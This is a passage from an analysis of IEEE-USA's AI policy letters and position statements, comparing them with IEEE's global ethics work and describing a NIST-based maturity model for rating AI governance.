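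The letter to USAID followed on 10 April 2024. An executive order of October 2023 had told the agency to publish a research agenda for AI outside the United States, and USAID had asked for comments on its outline. The reply uses the ethics work mainly as a set of tools:

- ***Ethically Aligned Design*** could be "a useful guide" to responsible research practice. The letter links to both the second draft and the First Edition.
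- **IEEE 7001** would let organisations assess a system's transparency or specify it in advance.
- **IEEE 7010** would help researchers add effects on people's well-being to an assessment of risk.
- **P7003** appears as a "roadmap" again, in the same sentence that IEEE SA had sent to Cassidy.

The passage on IEEE 7001 comes closest to proposing a 7000-series standard as the basis for a rule. It suggests that the standard could guide decisions on where transparency should be "potentially mandated", but does not specify who would impose the requirement or on which systems.

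The letter also promotes work on newer kinds of AI. P3426 is a project to measure what foundation models can do, using methods inspired by human IQ tests. P7014.1 is draft guidance on AI partners and assistants that imitate empathy.

An addendum lists 21 standards and projects, 14 of which were unfinished. It includes all 16 from the letter to Cassidy, mostly with the same descriptions. P3119, which was the model for a federal rule nine months earlier, is listed as one of the 21.

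Much of this fits USAID's request only loosely, because most of the standards guide organisations that build or run AI systems, while USAID wanted advice on research in other countries. P2890, a project on recording the origin of Indigenous peoples' data, would have been especially relevant to such research, but it appears only in the addendum. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that was the agenda's legal basis, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Request for Information* page.

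The table groups the six letters by the purpose of each citation. Every letter that recommends 7000-series standards by name was written on behalf of IEEE or IEEE SA. In letters written mainly on its own behalf, IEEE-USA mentioned the ethics programme only in an introduction or footnotes, and P3119 was the only project it based a proposal on.

| Letter | Speaks mainly for | Ethics work cited | Function |
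|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD, October 2018 | IEEE-USA | *Ethically Aligned Design*, standards in general | Credential |
| Senator Blumenthal, May 2023 | IEEE | CertifAIEd, IEEE 7000 | Recommended tools |
| White House science office, July 2023 | IEEE-USA | CertifAIEd and the standards portfolio, in footnotes | Supporting references for general advice |
| White House science office, July 2023 | IEEE-USA | P3119 | Model for a rule |
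| Senator Cassidy, September 2023 | IEEE SA | CertifAIEd, P7003 | Recommended tools |
| Senator Cassidy, September 2023 | IEEE SA | *Ethically Aligned Design*, catalogue of 16 standards and projects | Mostly credential |
| USAID, April 2024 | IEEE and IEEE SA | *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE 7001, P7003, IEEE 7010 | Recommended tools |
| Senator Peters, May 2024 | IEEE-USA | None | General support for standards |

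### Since 2025

The White House asked for public advice on AI twice in 2025, first for its AI Action Plan and then for a new research plan. NITRD published 10,068 responses to the first request and 333 to the second. A search found no filing from IEEE-USA or IEEE in either set.

IEEE-USA still supported ethics standards in general terms. Its 2025 priorities include "ensuring the use of standards related to privacy and ethics" in AI but name no specific standards. IEEE Spectrum's *Record Number of Members Visit U.S. Congress to Talk Tech Policy* (2025) reports that IEEE members' main requests to Congress that year included research funding and the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers and students access to computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

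IEEE-USA (2026) returned to that bill on 23 June, in a letter to the leaders of the House Science Committee. It also backed the Workforce for AI Trust Act, which aims to train people to build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI. IEEE-USA stressed competition with China and cited none of the ethics work, though it could have mentioned IEEE 7000 or the training that CertifAIEd offers to individuals. A two-page letter supporting two bills has little room for citations, so the omission is weak evidence that IEEE-USA's views had changed.

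In July 2025, IEEE's standards body, IEEE SA, was still promoting the 7000 series and CertifAIEd, and it called *Ethically Aligned Design* a "strong and relevant foundation" as AI changes.

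## Where do IEEE-USA's positions agree with the global ethics work, and where do they differ?

IEEE-USA and the Global Initiative agree on most principles for AI, including human rights, transparency, accountability and the need for government regulation. They differ mainly over whose interests come first. *Ethically Aligned Design* is about the well-being of people everywhere, while IEEE-USA also wants the United States to stay ahead of other countries. IEEE-USA makes demands about federal budgets, trade and lawsuits that a global standards body would have little reason to make.

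IEEE-USA's position statements are better evidence of its views than its letters are, because its board votes on the statements and some of the letters present IEEE SA's views.

### The policies each side started from

IEEE-USA adopted its first position statement on AI in 2017. The IEEE European Public Policy Initiative, which addressed European Union policymakers, issued its own the same year, and IEEE published a summary of both. The table compares the two statements with the policy aims in *Ethically Aligned Design*.

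| Subject | IEEE-USA, 2017 | European initiative, 2017 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Qualified AI workers for government, industry and universities | AI expertise in public bodies, retraining for workers | Expertise among policymakers, regulators and elected officials |
| Research | Enough research to keep the US in the lead | Bigger budgets and a strategy shared by the EU and its member states | Support for research on AI's ethical impact |
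| Rules | Effective regulation that protects well-being and fosters a robust industry | A policy on intellectual property, certification and standards | Consistent, locally adaptable regulation for safety and responsible design |
| The public | Understanding of rewards and risks | Trust, understanding and discourse | Education on ethical and societal impacts |
| Human rights | Not one of the four priorities | Not one of the four recommendations | Policy based on international human rights law |

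IEEE-USA and the European statement both called for more research money, more training and a better-informed public. Only IEEE-USA made national leadership the purpose of the research. It also listed regulation as a priority, while the European statement put more weight on certification and standards. IEEE-USA has hardly changed its list since, and all four of its 2017 priorities reappear, in similar words, among its priorities for 2025.

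Some of the agreement with *Ethically Aligned Design* probably comes from shared authors. According to Brink News, Mina Hanna chaired IEEE-USA's AI policy committee and co-chaired the policy committee of the Global Initiative.

The texts also overlap. Clifford Lau, a member of IEEE-USA's AI committee, explained the 2017 statement in an article for IEEE-USA. He argued that weak oversight could lead to technological failures and public controversy, which could then provoke rules that stifle whole industries or fail to protect anyone. The policy chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* opens with the same argument in much the same words. Lau's article came first, so the passage in the global report may have come from IEEE-USA.

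### Whose interest AI should serve

*Ethically Aligned Design* sets "eudaimonia", Aristotle's term for human flourishing, as its ultimate goal. It rejects "one-dimensional goals of increased productivity or gross domestic product" and draws on Confucian, Shinto and African Ubuntu ethics as well as Western philosophy.

IEEE-USA's position statements on AI end with a note that the organization promotes "the careers and public policy interests" of its American members. Its 2025 priorities include creating "high-value research and engineering jobs in the United States" and making more permanent visas available to foreign workers. These aims are ordinary for a professional association, but none of the global report's eight principles addresses them.

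IEEE-USA sometimes gives a national reason for recommending human rights principles. In its *RFI Response* (2018), the letter to the federal computing research office, IEEE-USA wrote that following the United Nations principles on business and human rights could ensure that "American technology is superior, more competitive, and universal". *Ethically Aligned Design* treats respect for human rights as an obligation whether or not it helps anyone compete.

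### What government should do

In its 2018 letter, IEEE-USA asked the government to double the budget of its robotics and intelligent systems programme in fiscal year 2020 and raise it to $1 billion within five years. That target was about four and a half times the planned spending for 2017, which Lau had put at $220.5 million. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation, NASA and NIST would share the money.

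IEEE-USA also wanted stronger protection for American intellectual property, and put the cost of theft at $300 billion a year. It proposed that any new federal advisory body on AI take part in two existing reviews, one that decides which technologies need export controls and one that examines foreign investments. But it warned the government not to "overregulate or inhibit private sector innovation".

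A global standards body could ask governments in general to fund research, as the Global Initiative did, but it could hardly ask one country to withhold AI technology from another, because engineers from both countries may belong to the same working group.

Five years later, IEEE-USA put more emphasis on enforcement. IEEE-USA's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the July letter to the White House science office, contains three demands that go well beyond standards:

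- **Licensing.** The government should consider registering and licensing "certain high-risk AI systems" so that they meet specific standards before anyone uses them. IEEE-USA did not say which systems or which agency it had in mind, and it oddly put the idea under the heading "Voluntary Self-Regulation".
- **Antitrust.** The government should enforce and strengthen competition law, including its scrutiny of mergers. IEEE-USA warned that companies with the largest models might propose regulations that suit them and burden newcomers.
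- **Private lawsuits.** "Suitably limited" rights to sue could make up for regulators' lack of resources. IEEE-USA's model was the Clayton Act, an antitrust law under which people and businesses can sue over harm from anticompetitive conduct. A small firm that lost money to an AI-driven scam could then go to court itself.

The antitrust demand belongs to a list that begins with "IEEE believes", although IEEE-USA's president sent the letter.

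IEEE-USA's *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which its board adopted four months later, includes neither licensing nor antitrust. A search found no newer AI position statement, so this is the best guide to what IEEE-USA formally supports. It replaced a 2021 version whose first group of recommendations concerned an AI-capable public and workforce, according to a summary in the library of NIGP (2023), a public purchasing association. The 2023 recommendations begin with the design and use of AI systems.

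In its 2023 statement, IEEE-USA still calls for substantial binding regulation. It wants legislation that holds designers, developers or deployers accountable for harm to individuals and groups, and it opposes immunity from liability. It would require organisations to audit the effects of their automated decision systems. It also wants the government to clarify when outsiders may legally take apart and test a proprietary system, an issue it had raised in 2018 on behalf of academics and journalists.

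IEEE-USA recommends that courts, too, allow the disclosure of a company's AI secrets, under a protective order, when the evidence is necessary to a case. For example, a defendant challenging software that linked him to a crime could have his experts examine it without the code becoming public.

These demands put the transparency and accountability principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* into legal form. A standard such as IEEE 7001 can define what a lawyer ought to be able to learn about a system, but only a court or a law can make the company disclose it. IEEE-USA's *Privacy, Equity, and Justice in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly calls for federal legislation on data ownership, the legal counterpart of the Global Initiative's principle of data agency.

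### The place of voluntary standards

IEEE-USA and the Global Initiative both think voluntary standards should work alongside law. The Global Initiative offered its report as guidance for standards, certification, regulation and legislation. In its 2023 statement, IEEE-USA recommends "soft law", such as standards and guidelines that the government does not directly enforce, where flexibility and experimentation are useful. It recommends regulation where enforcement matters most. It also wants the government to check whether existing law covers a problem before writing new rules for AI.

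IEEE-USA asks the government to prioritize standards for ethical and trustworthy AI, and to require that they come from a "market-driven consensus-based development process". Its statement cites neither *Ethically Aligned Design* nor the 7000 series. The only IEEE standard it mentions is IEEE 1012, which covers checking that systems work as intended, and that mention is in a footnote, in the title of an IEEE-USA publication. IEEE-USA had recommended the same standard to NIST in 2022, so its preference for an engineering standard over the ethics series looks fairly settled.

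### International relations

*Ethically Aligned Design* is meant for every country and suggests the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals as one measure of whether AI benefits people. IEEE-USA tends to distinguish between friendly and unfriendly countries. In 2018 it wanted closer scientific and diplomatic ties with six allies: Canada, the UK, Japan, France, South Korea and Germany.

The distinction is clearest in IEEE-USA's *Democratic Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). IEEE-USA wanted the United States to lead in developing a framework for AI that supports democracy, and to promote it among "allies and like-minded nations". It recommended limiting the personal data that foreign-operated internet platforms can collect about Americans, to stop "anti-democratic actors" from targeting propaganda at them. It also urged the government to combat actions that harm international standard-setting.

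That last request could affect IEEE SA directly. IEEE-USA did not name a country or define a harmful action, but IEEE SA depends on cooperation among experts from many countries, including China. A government that treated some of them as a threat could make that cooperation harder. The 2024 USAID letter, in a passage written for IEEE and IEEE SA, calls differences in "cultural and ethical perspectives and practices" the most challenging part of international work. IEEE SA has to manage such differences among its own participants, whereas IEEE-USA was advising a government on how to respond to rivals.

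The 2023 statement is closer to the global approach. IEEE-USA wants cooperation that includes developing countries and hopes good practice will become part of international agreements, but it still expects the United States to lead.

### IEEE-USA's maturity model

In July 2024, IEEE-USA's AI Policy Committee also published *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*, by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, for organisations that build or use AI. A maturity model is a scale that shows how far an organisation has developed an ability and where it could improve. This one is based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The original paper had come out in January (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Evolving AI Risk Management*, 2024).

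The model addresses the gap between what companies promise on AI ethics and what they do. The January paper cites 2022 figures showing that 76 percent of large companies reported some commitment to AI ethics, specialist staff or public leadership on it. Only 9 percent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 percent kept a log of incidents.

An evaluator works through 60 statements about what the organisation does, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". The statements fall under nine topics, and for a quicker result, the evaluator can score only the topics. Some statements apply only once a system reaches a certain stage, such as deployment.

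Each score depends on three measures, which the evaluator rates low, medium or high:

- **Coverage:** how much of the relevant part of NIST's framework the organisation's work addresses.
- **Robustness:** whether the work is regular, systematic and adaptable, with trained staff, enough resources and the involvement of senior managers.
- **Input diversity:** how wide a range of people inside and outside the organisation contribute to it.

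A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, the lowest. Totals of 4 or 5 give a score of 2, totals of 6 or 7 give a 3, a total of 8 gives a 4, and a total of 9 gives a 5, the highest.

For example, a company whose software ranks job applicants could be scored on the topic "measuring risk". The company tests for bias and security problems but not for several other risks, so its coverage is medium. The testing is properly funded, and trained staff run it every quarter under a written policy and report to senior managers, so robustness is high. Only the company's own engineers have a say, so input diversity is low. The total is 6 points and the score is 3. If the company also consulted job applicants, civil rights groups and staff from other departments, input diversity could rise to high, raising the total to 8 and the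 score to 4.

The evaluator must give evidence for each score and can then average the scores by NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) or by subject, such as privacy. A company with a high average for "govern" and low averages for the other three may have written policies that nobody follows.

Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that different evaluators are likely to score the same company differently. They also acknowledge that the model rates procedures without testing whether the results are fair, so a company could earn a high score and still do harm. IEEE 7000 has a similar limit.

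The January paper compares NIST's framework with two alternatives, the EU's AI Act and the maturity models of companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce. The researchers rejected the AI Act because many of its requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and because they didn't want companies to treat their model as a legal checklist. They thought the company models needlessly duplicated existing work, which makes it harder to compare organisations or relate a score to regulators' expectations. They chose NIST's framework because it was already influential, covers the social as well as the technical causes of harm, and lacked a way to measure an organisation's progress.

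The researchers do not discuss IEEE 7000, so they give no reason for not using it. It would have been an awkward basis for the maturity model because it guides a team in designing a particular system, while the model can be used to rate everything an organisation does with AI. NIST's name would also mean more to an American company or agency.

The model also includes something close to the implementation tiers that IEEE-USA sought from NIST in 2022 but did not get. Dotan and colleagues based their robustness measure on the tiers in NIST's privacy and cybersecurity frameworks. However, robustness measures the quality of an organisation's work rather than the harm its systems could do.

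### Does IEEE recommend what it sells?

Dotan and colleagues also object to the company models because technology companies have a stake in how people define good governance. A critic could say the same of IEEE. It sells standards and runs a certification programme, and its units tell the government that standards and certification are part of the answer.

In its 2023 position statement, IEEE-USA calls on the government to require AI standards that follow five principles: due process, openness, consensus, balance and a right of appeal. IEEE SA describes its own procedure in the same terms, so the rule would favour IEEE over a company or closed group that writes its own standards.

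One reply is that this procedure protects the public, because it should keep any single company from dictating the text. Other standards bodies that work the same way would also qualify, and long-standing federal policy defines consensus standards by much the same criteria. This is a good answer to the worry that IEEE's standards serve a few companies, but a weaker one to the worry about money, because IEEE benefits from wider use of its standards even if it wrote them fairly.

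Another reply is that IEEE gives away much of the ethics work. Anyone may share *Ethically Aligned Design* for non-commercial purposes, and several of the 7000-series standards are free. But free standards can attract customers. Longterm Wiki's *IEEE Ethics in Action* describes an IEEE SA website that offers certification and training alongside them.

The objection is strongest against the letters that recommend CertifAIEd by name, most of which were sent on behalf of IEEE or IEEE SA. It is weaker against IEEE-USA's own work. IEEE-USA built its maturity model on a free government framework, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were intent on selling IEEE's ethics standards. If each letter included a sentence stating IEEE's financial interest, officials could judge for themselves.

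### Different roles or real disagreement?

Most of the differences arise because the units have different jobs. IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* describes IEEE-USA's AI Policy Committee as an advocate for members' legislative and regulatory needs, with positions that reflect the consensus of members in the United States. A committee with that job would naturally discuss federal budgets and American competitiveness.

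IEEE's other units also adapt to their audiences. The slides for *Where to for EU AI policy?*, a 2019 IEEE webinar for members, introduced *Ethically Aligned Design*, the P7000 projects and the planned ethics certification just after discussing coming EU legislation. The IEEE Standards Association later worked with three European partners on a specification for assessing AI that combines CertifAIEd with two European schemes and follows the EU's AI Act. Similarly, IEEE-USA's committee chose NIST's framework for an American audience.

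IEEE requires its units to respect its global policies, but *Ethically Aligned Design* is not one of those policies, so IEEE-USA could contradict it without breaking the rule.

Two differences are harder to explain by the two groups' different roles. The first concerns very advanced AI. The Global Initiative had a committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. In his 2017 article, by contrast, Lau worried that "Hollywood science fiction" would lead to bad policy, and he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". But Lau was writing as one committee member, and IEEE-USA's board did not adopt that view in its 2023 statement.

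The second difference concerns risk. IEEE-USA's 2023 statement calls for "risk-mitigating frameworks", and its maturity model is based on NIST's risk framework. IEEE describes the renewed Global Initiative as seeking a "paradigm shift" away from risk-centred governance. This disagreement about method would matter to a company deciding whether to start from a list of risks or from the values its product should serve. But the report that would make the case for this shift is still unpublished, and IEEE SA itself helped NIST improve a risk framework in 2022. The disagreement may therefore be as much within IEEE SA as between IEEE SA and IEEE-USA.
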